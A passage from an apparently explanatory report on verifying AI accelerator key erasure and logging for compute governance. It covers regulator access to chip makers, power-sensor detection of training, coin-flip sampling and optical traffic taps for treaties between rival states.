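A regulator usually deals with companies that buy their accelerators rather than make them. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few firms, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply chain, such as NVIDIA in chip design and TSMC in manufacturing. A regulator with authority over the maker could demand the design files, choose a laboratory, take chips for scanning, and punish a maker that kept copies of keys. An owner who wanted to exploit a flaw in erasure would then need the maker's help or a very good laboratory of their own.

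For most companies, that would probably be enough evidence for all three claims, once the maker had also tested its own process for imprints and fuse traces. The evidence is weaker when the owner designs its own accelerators, as Google does with its TPUs, because a company that wanted to hide a training run would also control the design and the key records. It is also weaker for a regulator in a country with no influence over the maker.

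A regulator can also rely less on erasure by collecting logs every month. Sensors outside the chip provide a check that doesn't involve the chip's keys. Kimpson cites work by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a statistical model recognised training from a GPU's electrical current with 97% accuracy, even for families of AI models that were new to it.

### A treaty between rival states

Rival states may distrust each other's factories and laboratories as well as data centres. The United States could not accept a Chinese maker's word that its chips erase their keys, and China could not accept NVIDIA's word about chips in American data centres. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges of on-chip verification, and say that insecure chips may need replacing.

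The states would need an open design, a sample that neither side could steer, and a reliable way to compare scanned chips with the design. Only the sampling is straightforward. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses *coin-flip protocols* to generate random numbers jointly. Typically, each side commits to a hidden number, both reveal their numbers, and the combined result is random if either side was honest. Two states could use such a protocol to choose which chips to scan, but not to make a log key, because both would see the result.

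The evidence is not yet good enough for a treaty to rely solely on on-chip erasure, because there is no proven way to match a chip to its design and there are no published tests of key traces in current AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a system that does not depend on erasure. Taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world would record hashes of all traffic, using passive optical splitters instead of a processor that both sides have to trust. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it.

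Such a tap could also protect an on-chip log. If each chip sent a hash of its log through the tap once a day, the owner could no longer change the entries covered by that hash without detection, even with a perfect copy of K₃. A surviving old key would then leave less than a day of past entries open to tampering.
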